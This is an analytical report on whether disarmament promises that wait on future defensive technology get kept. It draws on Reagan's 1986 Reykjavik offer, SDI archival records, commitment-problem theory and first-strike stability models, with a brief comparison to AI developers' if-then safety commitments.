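# Do Disarmament Promises Conditioned on Future Defensive Technology Get Kept?

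## What the question covers and how a verdict is reached

In October 1986, at a summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, US President Ronald Reagan offered Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a ten-year bargain on nuclear missiles. Each country would halve its strategic offensive arms (the long-range missiles and bombers able to reach the other's homeland) by the end of 1991 and scrap its remaining offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996. Until then, neither would use its right to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement that restricted defences against such missiles. After that, "either side could deploy defenses if it so chose" unless the two agreed otherwise, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 250*, a secret order Reagan signed three weeks after the summit.

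An offer of this sort is a conditional promise, a commitment to give up, limit or delay something if a stated condition comes true. Governments have made a number of these promises about weapons. Reagan's can't fairly be called kept or broken, because Gorbachev did not accept it and Reagan therefore never owed the cuts he had offered. Gorbachev wanted the second five years to eliminate bombers as well as missiles, and both sides to keep tests of space-based defences inside the laboratory. The American notes of the last session, in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), show that the two men failed to agree because of the laboratory clause.

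Reagan also described the offer in more than one way. In *Address to the Nation on Iceland*, televised the next evening, Reagan (1986) set out the ten-year plan but also told viewers of another proposal. The United States would continue the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence research programme he had announced in 1983, and let Soviet observers watch the tests. If the programme proved practical, both countries would eliminate their missiles and the United States would then share the defence. This second account puts a working defence before disarmament, whereas the text under discussion when the talks ended would eliminate the missiles first, whether or not a defence worked. Reagan even told Gorbachev that the United States might never build a defence because it might cost too much. Checking the shared-defence version would therefore mean looking for a successful test,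 while checking the written text would require little more than tracking dates and counting missiles.

### Missiles, defences and retaliation

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts to its target. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022), the engines of an intercontinental missile, one with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, burn for three to five minutes. On a flight from North Korea to the continental United States, the warhead, which carries the explosive, then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

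An interceptor is a rocket designed to stop the missile or its warhead somewhere along that path. Modern American interceptors mostly destroy the target by flying into it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The interceptors and the radars that find and track the target make up an ABM system.

Neither superpower in the Cold War could stop a large missile attack, so each relied on deterrence by retaliation. The victim of a first strike would have enough weapons left to destroy the attacker, and an attacker who knew this would have no reason to start. Defences deter by what strategists call denial, in which the enemy holds back because the attack will probably fail. Reagan wanted to lean more on defence, though he did not propose to give up retaliation. Under his offer both countries would have kept nuclear bombers and cruise missiles, which fly slowly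 enough to leave hours for a decision, compared with about thirty minutes for ballistic missiles.

Reagan asked his television audience how a defence of the United States could threaten anyone. It might do so by protecting the country from retaliation if it struck first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and one also has a defence that can stop 100. Against a full attack, that defence is close to useless, because 900 missiles get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the other side's missiles on the ground, the defence can stop all 100 that remain. *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts that this is why many arms control theorists class effective missile defences with fast, accurate missiles as destabilising weapons. In a crisis, both give the other side a reason to fire early, before it loses the means to fire at all.

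Soviet leaders reasoned in this way from the start. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reported that Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union when Reagan announced the programme, called it "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union". Reagan knew of the problem too, so his puzzled question on television was at least partly rhetorical. In the 1983 speech, which the Center for History and New Media reproduces, he conceded that people could see defences paired with offensive weapons as "fostering an aggressive policy". Four months before Reykjavik, his national security adviser, John Poindexter, circulated a summary of the president's views, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. According to the summary, Reagan thought the Soviets opposed SDI because they "genuinely believe" that the United States sought a first-strike advantage.

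The American Physical Society's panel points out that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, since a single warhead can destroy a city. But the programme affects the arms race from the start, because a rival begins responding years before anyone can say whether the defence works. The issue is current. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence, later renamed Golden Dome, and Congress has provided $24.4 billion towards it and related work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

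### What governments promise, and on what condition

The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Disarmament in Modern History* defines disarmament as an effort to eliminate a category of weapons completely. Arms limitation caps or reduces the category without eliminating it. Diplomats usually negotiate such limits, but a government can also adopt them alone, as a political commitment with no legal force. A moratorium halts an activity, such as testing or deployment, for a fixed or open-ended time, but leaves the weapons and factories in place. In 1983, for instance, Andropov insisted that the Soviet Union was observing its own moratorium on deploying medium-range missiles in Europe, and accused Reagan of lying when Reagan denied it.

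The three kinds of promise differ in practice in how quickly the promisor can go back. A government can end a moratorium in an afternoon, but it needs years to rebuild missiles it has cut up. Reagan's offer at Reykjavik combined a 50 percent limit, the elimination of ballistic missiles, and a ten-year halt to the deployment of advanced defences, so a government could have kept one part of it and broken another.

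The conditions fall into four kinds.

- A *promise awaiting a defence* takes the form "we will disarm once a working defence exists". Reagan's proposal to scrap missiles and share SDI if it proved practical belongs here.
- A *promise conditional on no defence* reverses the link: "we will limit our weapons as long as you do not build a defence". Gorbachev made an offer of this kind at Reykjavik when he tied deep cuts to strict limits on American missile defence.
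- A *promise awaiting a substitute* takes the form "we will give up this weapon once something else can do its job". In 1998 the Clinton administration undertook to join the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines by 2006 if it had found and fielded suitable alternatives.
- A *promise awaiting control or safety measures* holds something back until people can manage its dangers. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until researchers had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them.

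Some developers of artificial intelligence have made promises of this last kind, called if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability, the developer must have stated safeguards in place before continuing work. Others propose a pause, which would halt the training or release of more capable systems until safeguards mature. The history of weapons promises is one of the few sources of evidence on how people behave after agreeing to wait for a technology that does not yet exist.

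A successful interceptor test brings disarmament closer if the promise is to disarm once a defence exists, but it may end disarmament if the promise depends on there being no defence. At Reykjavik, Reagan saw the American research programme into missile defence as the insurance that made disarmament safe, while Gorbachev thought the same programme made disarmament impossible.

### Four questions and five verdicts

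A verdict on any of these promises depends on four things: what exactly the promisor promised, what event or finding (the trigger) would make the promise fall due, who judged whether the trigger had occurred, and what the promisor then did.

It can be hard to tell even what was promised. In the last session at Reykjavik, Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. The directive he signed in November covers only ballistic missiles, and Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) observe in *The Reykjavik File* that it omits the broader statement. It makes sense to judge a promise by its last formal text and to treat looser remarks as evidence of what the speaker hoped for.

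Triggers range from a date, which anyone can check, to a vague phrase such as "the system works". The trigger in Poindexter's summary of June 1986 is vague. Each side would share its defence after jointly witnessed testing had shown that it worked, but the summary does not specify who would decide this or whether the defence had to stop, for example, one missile on a known path or hundreds with decoys. Observers from both countries could have watched the same test and reached opposite conclusions. The two governments already disagreed about which tests the ABM Treaty allowed. At Reykjavik, Reagan proposed leaving that question to negotiators in Geneva, while Gorbachev wanted it settled in the text. If the promisor alone decides whether its trigger has been met, it can delay indefinitely without breaking its promise.

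Reagan asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, for a plan to reach zero ballistic missiles by 1996. He ordered existing missile and SDI programmes to continue unchanged in the meantime, reasoning that Moscow would accept any early concession without giving anything in return. By mid-November the administration was already backing away from the idea under criticism from allies and Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Joint Chiefs, Key Agencies to Study Plan to Scrap All*. In *Elimination of Ballistic Missiles*, a 1987 memorandum to the president, Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, reported the Chiefs' reply that they could hold either the risk or the budget steady, but not both. He advised against further analysis unless the Soviets moved, and Reagan agreed. None of this breaks a promise, because Gorbachev had not accepted the offer,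 but it bears on whether the United States could have carried it out.

The answers lead to one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|
| Kept | The promise fell due and the promisor honoured it |
| Broken | The promise fell due and the promisor did not honour it |
| Lapsed | The promise ended before its condition came true |
| Withdrawn | The promisor cancelled the promise before it could fall due |
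| Never agreed | The other side did not accept the offer |

Reagan's ten-year plan belongs in the last row. A promise conditional on no defence is judged slightly differently from the rest because the promisor must restrain itself from the first day. It keeps the promise if it stays within the limits for as long as the other side builds no defence.

A promise lapses if its condition is never met, and is broken if the condition is met but the promisor doesn't act. Someone who promises to sell the car once a bus route opens has broken no promise if the route never opens. People often confuse the two outcomes because both leave the weapons in place. A broken promise is evidence about the promisor, who had the chance to act and did not, while a lapsed one is mainly evidence about the condition, which may have been too hard to meet or too vague for anyone to recognise when it was met. But a government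 that controls the research can act in bad faith by underfunding it and then expressing regret that the alternative never arrived, so a finding that a promise lapsed doesn't settle how hard the promisor tried.

### Limits of the evidence

The cases are few, and they differ in almost everything except the form of the promise. Percentages would mean very little, because moving one disputed case from "lapsed" to "broken" could change the overall picture. The cases can still support a comparison of how particular promises succeeded or failed.

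Most of the documents are American. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that historians struggle to judge whether arms negotiations succeeded because so few documents are available from key participants such as the Soviet Union. Reykjavik is unusually well documented. Savranskaya and Blanton compared the American and Soviet transcripts and found no direct contradictions, but many of their Soviet documents came from one man, Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev, who donated his diary and notes. The American record also has gaps. The list of extra nuclear weapons the Joint Chiefs wanted is still secret in the published summary of their study.

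Researchers mostly study famous promises. Reykjavik attracts historians because two leaders came close to a sweeping nuclear disarmament agreement and then left without one. Modest promises that officials kept on schedule leave fewer records, so the known cases probably overrepresent failures, though nobody can measure by how much.

Finally, many of these promises were partly negotiating moves, and the people making them may have expected a refusal. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, with a ban on space weapons testing in the first stage, Reagan wondered in his diary whether it was a "publicity stunt", according to the National Security Archive. Critics later called Reagan's own Reykjavik offer a public relations gesture, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iceland Offer Seen Leaving U.S. Vulnerable*. Such suspicions are hard to test, and even a correct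 one may not predict the outcome. For example, when Reagan offered in 1981 to cancel new medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own, peace activists said he had designed the offer to be rejected, but in December 1987 he and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating both countries' ground-launched missiles of that class.

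## Theory: why a promise that waits for a defence is hard to keep

A government can sincerely promise to disarm and still not do it. Political scientists have long studied why rivals fail to make or keep bargains that would benefit them both, and their work points to four obstacles to keeping a promise to disarm once a defence works. First, having a defence changes what the government wants. Second, the government often decides for itself whether the defence works. Third, inspections strict enough to prove compliance may reveal secrets. Fourth, during the transition, when countries are cutting weapons while building defences, whoever strikes first may suffer less.

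### Protection changes what the promisor wants

War is expensive, so two rivals who agree on its likely outcome should be able to find terms that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that one reason they sometimes can't is the commitment problem. No court or police force can hold a government to a bargain, so the bargain lasts only while both sides prefer to keep it. If country A is about to grow stronger, country B knows that A will soon be able to demand better terms, whatever A promises today.

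Neither country has to be greedy or dishonest for this to happen. Before 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia might have wanted to promise restraint. Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Once Russia had the stronger army, Austria would have had to give way, and Russia would have pressed its advantage whatever its leaders had intended.

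A promise to disarm once a defence works has the same weakness. Before the defence works, B's missiles can destroy A, so A has good reason to offer to give up its missiles if B gives up its own. Afterwards, B's missiles threaten A much less, while A's missiles give it more bargaining power than ever because B has no defence. A must therefore keep its promise just when it has least to gain from doing so, and B can foresee this from the day A makes the offer.

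Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before it wrecks a bargain. In his simplest case, war destroys a fraction *d* of whatever the two sides are bargaining over, and A's chance of winning a war is about to rise by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, B does better to fight now than to wait when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half, no rise is big enough, because a probability can't go up by more than 100 percentage points. Nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what most governments care about, so under this formula B has little reason to attack. But B can respond in less destructive ways, such as building more missiles, fitting them with decoys, or refusing to sign. Powell finds the same mechanism in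 models of coups, civil wars and bureaucratic politics, where a group that expects to lose power does something wasteful to secure what it has.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that itself confers military power. The two never fight if each small concession shifts the odds only slightly, but bargaining can break down if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts them sharply. By analogy, if A's defence improves over twenty years, B has time to adjust and to ask for something in return at each stage. B has no such time if the defence starts working all at once.

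Fearon also suggests a remedy, which is for a country that is growing stronger to give away some of its new strength, as European powers did when they allowed their rivals territory to compensate for their own gains. Reagan's proposal to share SDI fits this description, because neither country would gain on the other if both had the defence. But the United States was promising to share the defence later, once it worked, so Moscow would have had to trust that promise in order to believe the promise to disarm.

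Governments don't always follow these incentives. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, criticises Washington for observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, American governments sometimes keep promises long after doing so has stopped serving their interests. But the criticism concerns limits already in force, which a government can observe by carrying on as before. Scrapping a missile force because a defence now works would require a large and expensive new decision, probably by a president who had not made the promise.

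A disarmament promise that holds only while neither country has a defence avoids part of the problem. Both countries remain exposed while it holds, so neither gains on the other by keeping it. The promise becomes harder to keep once one of them believes it could build a defence worth having.

### The promisor often judges the trigger

Somebody has to decide that the defence works. Anna (1985), in *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, noted that the Reagan administration's only consistently stated near-term goal for SDI was to find out whether a defence was "feasible". People disagreed about what that meant. The long-term goal also changed. In 1983 Reagan wanted to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", but in a presidential directive the following year the goal was "enhancing deterrence", which Anna considered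 a dilution.

The choice between those goals could move the trigger date by decades. Missile silos are easier to protect than cities because they are hardened against blast and a defender can tolerate losing some of them. A system that saved most American silos would strengthen deterrence without making Soviet missiles obsolete. Anna thought the army could field interceptors of roughly this kind in the mid-to-late 1990s. He wrote that the arrival of more ambitious systems, whether in the 1980s, the 1990s or the next century, would depend largely on how officials defined the programme's objectives. Officials could therefore have made the promise fall due earlier as easily as later by redefining the programme.

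Officials who want money to deploy a defence have reason to announce that it works. But if that announcement would also oblige them to scrap missiles, they have reason to ask for another test. Unless the promise sets the same standard for both decisions, the government can say the system works well enough to deploy but not well enough to justify scrapping missiles.

Anna's own advice shows how the years of waiting can work against the promise. He wanted early deployments partly because production creates jobs, and jobs create political support that a research programme lacks. That support would be for building defences, and nobody's job would depend on scrapping missiles afterwards. He also expected the transition to take several decades, during which the United States would need its offensive weapons to deter the Soviet Union from using force to stop the deployment. He recommended modernising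 those weapons and speeding up work on decoys and manoeuvring warheads that could get through Soviet defences. A country could follow this advice without violating a promise to disarm later, but it would reach the due date with better missiles than it had when it made the promise and a larger industry supporting them.

### Inspection can expose secrets

Even a promisor that wants to comply has to prove that it is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments sign so few agreements to limit weapons, despite the high cost of arming, because inspections can make a country easier to attack. Fear of secret cheating is not a full explanation in their view, because a country could dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. But an inspector who visits a base to check that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

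Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Invented numbers can illustrate the first requirement in their model. Suppose the agreement is worth 20 to country B, a secret weapons programme has a 10 percent chance of succeeding before the next check, and success would be worth 50. Ignoring the programme's cost and any discount for delay, B does better to comply if inspectors have at least a 17 percent chance of catching a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. If success would be worth 150, they need a 72 percent chance. Inspectors therefore need a better chance of detecting cheating when B has more to gain from it. Coe and Vaynman point out that this makes a ban harder to police than a cap, because a few hidden warheads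 matter much more against a country that has none than against a country that has a hundred.

Iraq in the 1990s shows what happens when the two requirements conflict. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The sites they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same service guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspection of its armed forces because its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

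Negotiators can sometimes find ways to check compliance without exposing military secrets. In the talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 provided for more limited inspections. American designers had developed a sensor for a missile factory's exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones. A country that can monitor another from outside may need no inspectors. Strategic arms talks succeeded in 1972 after similar talks had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the success to the arrival of spy satellites that could count missile silos.

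A promise to disarm once a defence is ready requires proof both that the missiles are gone and that the defence works. The second may be harder to share, because anyone who learns how a radar distinguishes warheads from decoys also learns something about how to fool it. A neutral inspector could in principle report only "yes" or "no", but each side would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated the inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did with the UN team in Iraq. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, still counts proving compliance without greater exposure to espionage among the technical challenges any new agreement would have to overcome.

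### The transition can reward striking first

When one government arms for its own safety, it often makes its neighbours less safe, and they arm in turn. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Defensive weapons such as fortresses ought to ease it, since they can't be used to invade anyone. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, measure the advantage of defence by how much an attacker has to spend on forces to take territory, compared with what the defender has spent. This reasoning doesn't apply well to nuclear missiles, because they can destroy a country without taking any of it, and a shield against them weakens the other side's power to retaliate.

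Suppose B has 1,000 nuclear warheads and no defence, while A has a defence that stops 80 percent of the warheads B fires. If A strikes first and destroys 70 percent of B's warheads on the ground, B has 300 left to fire in return, and 60 land. If B strikes first with all 1,000, 200 land. The table compares this case with three others.

| B's forces and A's defence | Warheads that land on A if A strikes first | Warheads that land on A if B strikes first |
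|---|---|---|
| 1,000 warheads, 30% survive an attack, no defence | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 warheads, 30% survive an attack, defence stops 80% | 60 | 200 |
| 100 warheads, 30% survive an attack, defence stops 80% | 6 | 20 |
| 500 warheads, 90% survive an attack, defence stops 40% | 270 | 300 |

In the first two rows, the defence cuts from 700 to 140 the number of warheads that A spares itself by striking first, which isn't quite what people usually say about missile defence. The defence makes things worse by weakening B's retaliation. B could once count on landing 300 warheads even after a surprise attack, and now it can count on only 60. Sixty would still be a catastrophe, but if A's leaders came to think it bearable, say because they were sure war was coming anyway, they would have a reason to strike first that they lacked before. B's leaders can't know what A's leaders would find bearable.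 In a crisis, B's leaders would know that they could land 200 warheads by firing at once and perhaps only 60 by waiting, and A's leaders would know that B's leaders knew this.

Outside a crisis, B's obvious response is to build more warheads. It would now need 5,000 to land 300 after an attack by A. So the defence that was supposed to make disarmament possible has given B a reason to enlarge its arsenal fivefold.

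The example is simplified. It ignores A's warheads, which would devastate B whoever fired first and so give B a strong reason not to start. It assumes that B aims all its warheads across A's territory, but B might first target the radars that the defence depends on. It also assumes that the defence always stops 80 percent of incoming warheads. A real defence has a fixed number of interceptors, and one that could stop 800 warheads out of 1,000 would have plenty for the 300 left after A's attack. Far fewer than 60 would then land, and A would gain more by striking first than the table shows. Finally, nobody would know the percentages beforehand. Doubt about them should make A more reluctant to attack, but it also pushes B to assume the worst.

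Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, studied the problem with fuller models in the 1980s. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found no undue instability in the forces of the time. They warned that cutting numbers alone does little for stability and may harm it, because the types of weapon and how a country bases them matter more. The third row of the table shows why. If B cuts its arsenal to 100 warheads without making them harder to hit, A can expect only six warheads in return for a surprise attack. In the fourth row, B has given up half its warheads but made the rest much harder to destroy, and A's defence is half as good. B can then land almost as many warheads by waiting as by firing first, so it has little reason to hurry.

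Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, added defences to the model and concluded that a nationwide defence generally erodes stability when either superpower deploys it in competition with the other's offensive forces. They allowed that a small defence against accidental launches or attacks by third countries might do no harm, though the first phase of the planned American system seemed too large to fit that description. They also considered effective bomber forces critical to any move towards reliance on defence. Missile defences don't stop bombers, so bombers would preserve some ability to retaliate as missiles lost their value. Reagan's offer at Reykjavik would have let both countries keep their bombers, which on this reasoning was one of its better features.

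There are good reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Fearon, who includes first-strike advantages among his commitment problems, doubts that they have ever caused a war by themselves and thinks they mostly make other disputes harder to settle. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overrated the advantage of attacking first, he does not find them reasoning that they had to attack however the dispute turned out. In his model, a peaceful settlement remains possible as long as the advantage of striking first is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war, and for nuclear powers those costs are immense. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, reports that by 1963 President John F. Kennedy had realised that an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. A president who thought like that would probably not see an opportunity in 60 warheads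 either. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, some scholars go further and doubt that anyone can sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising kinds, or that governments make policy on that basis.

B's fear undermines a promise to disarm, though, even if A would never attack. If B suspects that A is preparing to protect itself from retaliation, B will not agree to cut the weapons it would retaliate with.

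### The same defence as insurance

The result is different at the end of disarmament. Suppose that both countries have agreed to scrap all their nuclear weapons, and B secretly keeps 50 warheads. All 50 can land if A has no defence, but only 10 can if A has the 80 percent defence. B would then have to hide 250 warheads to do the damage that 50 could do against an undefended A, and 250 are much harder to hide.

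The defence would make cheating less rewarding, but it would not make A safe from a cheat, because ten warheads could still destroy ten cities. In the earlier example, inspectors needed a 72 percent chance of catching a secret programme when success was worth 150 to the cheat. If a defence reduced that value by 80 percent, to 30, they would need only about a 6 percent chance. The value would probably fall by less, since B might extract large concessions by revealing even a few warheads that could get through. Even so, it seems that a country with a defence could disarm with looser inspection, which would help because intrusive inspection is one of the things that make deep cuts so hard to agree.

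Defence works as insurance against cheating only if both sides have it. If only A has a defence and A hides 50 warheads, all 50 can land on B, and B has no weapons left to reply with. B would be foolish to disarm on those terms. Both sides therefore need defences of roughly equal quality, which makes Reagan's talk of sharing seem less eccentric than many of his critics thought.

An 80 percent defence is thus alarming when B has 1,000 warheads and reassuring when it is supposed to have none, and the two countries have to get from one situation to the other. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, concluded that they could do so without passing through a period in which either had a great incentive to strike first, if both added highly survivable defences to their existing missile forces. A stable transition becomes less likely if an attacker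 can destroy the defences, or if both countries go on deploying weapons that can destroy hardened targets without protecting their own. Kent's later, more pessimistic study with Thaler looked at defences built in competition with the other side's missiles, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that countries can make the transition safely only if they cooperate closely throughout.

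Cuts can also help the defence. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argued that real reductions in offensive weapons would make defences more effective, and Anna wrote that limits on those weapons would make each level of defence feasible sooner. A defence with 200 perfect interceptors stops a fifth of an attack by 1,000 warheads and all of an attack by 200. On this view, a country that refuses to cut anything until a defence works makes the task as hard as possible, because the defence must then work against a full-sized arsenal. If the two sides reduce their missiles as they build their defences, each stage requires less capable technology and less trust. However, Anna thought the Soviet Union would try for some time to defeat American defences with better missiles, and would negotiate seriously only as those missiles lost their military value.

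### What the evidence covers, and what to look for in the cases

Most of this is reasoning about rational governments, with history as illustration. Coe and Vaynman come closest to a systematic test, with case studies of Iraq from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War, where they compare two pairs of negotiations. They chose these settings for their variety. The arms races in them account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases are important, but they are not necessarily a representative sample. In an appendix, they also show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm, as the superpowers could.

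They ask whether governments reach an agreement, and say much less about whether governments honour it ten years later. In this report's terms, they explain why so many offers end as "never agreed". Other scholars, including Barbara Koremenos, have studied whether agreements contain escape or withdrawal clauses. These clauses matter for the verdicts because a government that uses one lawfully has withdrawn its promise rather than broken it. But counting clauses can't show how a government behaves when a promise to disarm falls due. Signed treaties probably include very few promises that await a defence, since most such offers were never signed.

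Governments can also keep or abandon a promise for political reasons unrelated to its condition. Cameron argues that the superpowers used arms control largely to manage other worries, including West Germany's nuclear ambitions, the spread of nuclear weapons and restless allies. Successive American governments kept improving their nuclear forces under the agreements, partly to reassure those allies.

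With those cautions, the theory yields four predictions that the history of actual promises can test.

- Promises should hold better when both sides can observe the trigger. Frequent breaches of promises with plain triggers, such as a date or a count of silos, would count against this.
- They should hold better when someone other than the promisor judges the trigger. If promisors that judged their own triggers usually declared them met and then acted, the worry about self-judging would be overdone.
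- They should hold better when the parties carry them out in steps, so that neither side gains a large advantage at once and each can stop if the other does. One large act of disarmament at the end of a long wait should be the hardest kind to secure.
- They should hold better when honouring them costs the promisor little at the time they fall due. The cost that matters is the cost on that day, which may be much higher than it looked when the promisor gave its word.

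These features tend to occur together, because a government is more likely to accept a clear trigger and an outside judge when it already expects to give up little by keeping the promise. When a government keeps such a promise, it is hard to tell which feature was responsible. Mixed cases are more informative, such as a promise that required a large sacrifice but had a clear trigger, or one that required little but let the government decide when it fell due.

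## Archives: Reagan's offer to scrap missiles and share defences

Between 1983 and 1986 Reagan and his advisers reversed the order of their proposal. In 1983 he hoped that a working missile defence would lead to disarmament. The text he put to Gorbachev at Reykjavik would have scrapped the missiles first, without requiring either country to build a defence. His promise to share the defence also became much smaller.

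### From a hope to a dated offer

When Reagan launched the programme, he committed the United States to research but did not promise to disarm. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) said only that the research "could pave the way for arms control measures to eliminate the weapons themselves". He warned that the work might not be finished before the end of the century, and that the United States would modernise its nuclear forces in the meantime. Even if the research had succeeded quickly, he would not have owed the Soviet Union the removal of any missiles.

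Two years later his officials still could not explain how a new defence fitted with deep cuts in missiles. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, discussed this in a private note he dictated in February 1985, since published by the Office of the Historian. He said that SDI and deep reductions were "both articles of faith with the President", and that the government had left reconciling them to a committee process that could not handle such basic questions. Meanwhile, Soviet officials were arguing that they would have to build more missiles if SDI went ahead.

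Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator who advised Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz on arms control, set out an answer in a speech in Philadelphia that month. He called it the strategic concept. In the first phase, lasting about ten years, the two countries would make radical cuts in offensive nuclear arms. During the transition that followed, they would rely more and more on non-nuclear defences. In the last phase, they might eliminate nuclear weapons altogether. Cuts would therefore begin before anyone had a working defence, which would help with the later, harder steps.

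Nitze also proposed tests for deciding whether a defence was worth deploying. It had to be effective and able to survive an attack on itself, and adding to it had to cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome it. These tests were much clearer than the word "feasible", which the administration generally used, but Nitze did not propose that passing them should oblige anyone to scrap missiles. The tests angered supporters of SDI. In *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of a biography of Nitze, Wilson (2024) quotes Daniel Graham, a retired general who led a missile defence lobbying group, as saying that Nitze had put them in "to kill" the programme. General William Burns, who had served under Nitze, replied that the tests would stop an early deployment of something nobody knew would work.

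Reagan's own guidance of June 1986 was closer to a plan. Besides the jointly witnessed tests and the sharing described earlier, he wanted neither side to deploy an ABM system until both had agreed to reduce their ballistic missiles. Each stage of deployment would then be "linked and phased" to actual reductions, according to the Office of the Historian. Theorists recommend roughly this stepwise arrangement because neither side would get far ahead of the other.

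Shultz went to see Reagan the next day with a similar plan and an additional purpose. His key aim, he said, was "how to lock in SDI" for the administrations that followed. The United States could accept a promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for five or six years, because it would need that long to decide whether to deploy anyway. The Soviets had said they would need about as long to make deep cuts. Shultz thought the two schedules could be linked, so that the prospect of an American defence would keep the reductions going. Reagan said this seemed "akin" to what he had in mind.

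On 25 July Reagan sent Gorbachev a formal offer. According to *The Strategic Concept*, until the end of 1991 both sides would limit themselves to the research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty allowed. A country that then wanted to go further would have to "share the benefits" of its defensive system, provided that both agreed to eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles. If they reached no agreement within two more years, either could deploy a defence on six months' notice.

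The call to eliminate missiles came from an objection to sharing defences. Reagan had first wanted only to formalise his offer to share, as he explained in the directive he signed after Reykjavik, which the Office of the Historian has published in full. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger objected that it made little sense to share a defence with a country that kept large numbers of missiles for defeating it. Reagan's advisers then agreed to call for a plan to eliminate the missiles. In June a successful test would have been enough to trigger sharing, but by late July the Soviet Union also had to agree to give up its most important weapons.

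The letter's terms favoured the United States if Moscow refused. Washington would have been free by about the middle of 1994 to deploy a defence while keeping all its missiles, the combination Soviet leaders feared most. Waiting until then would also have been a very small concession. In *Electronic Message From Peter Rodman of the National Security Council Staff*, Rodman described a long argument with Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, who thought that a pledge not to deploy for seven and a half years would reduce SDI to a bargaining chip. Rodman disagreed, and advised Poindexter to make clear to Congress that the United States had "not pledged to 'delay' SDI in any sense", since the period matched the schedule officials already expected.

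### What "sharing" came to mean

George Keyworth, who had been Reagan's science adviser, championed the idea of sharing. In 1985 he and a colleague named Meyer worked on a paper proposing joint American and Soviet control of missile defences, which Meyer sent to William Casey, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In his covering note, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*, Meyer explained that they had left out a paragraph on the technology of joint control because it would "confuse and divert the reader". He wrote that their basic point was that "this is a political proposal". Keyworth put the idea to Reagan in a letter that December.

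An interagency group then considered the technology that the paper had left out. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* reported the group's findings to Reagan in July 1986, at about the time of the letter to Gorbachev. The group judged joint control unsuitable because, depending on the arrangements, the Soviets might be able to tamper with the system secretly so that it failed when the United States needed it, or might learn enough about it to develop countermeasures.

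The group also drew up ten criteria for judging other ways of sharing. Any method had to

- fit American strategy, keep crises stable and allow verification;
- leave allies and alliances no weaker;
- protect American intelligence sources and methods;
- leave the United States able to build an effective defence;
- show credibly that the United States did not seek superiority;
- comply with American policy on technology transfer;
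- give each side access to the other's advances where appropriate;
- be technically possible;
- be invulnerable to circumvention or countermeasures; and
- cost no more than the benefit the United States would get from it.

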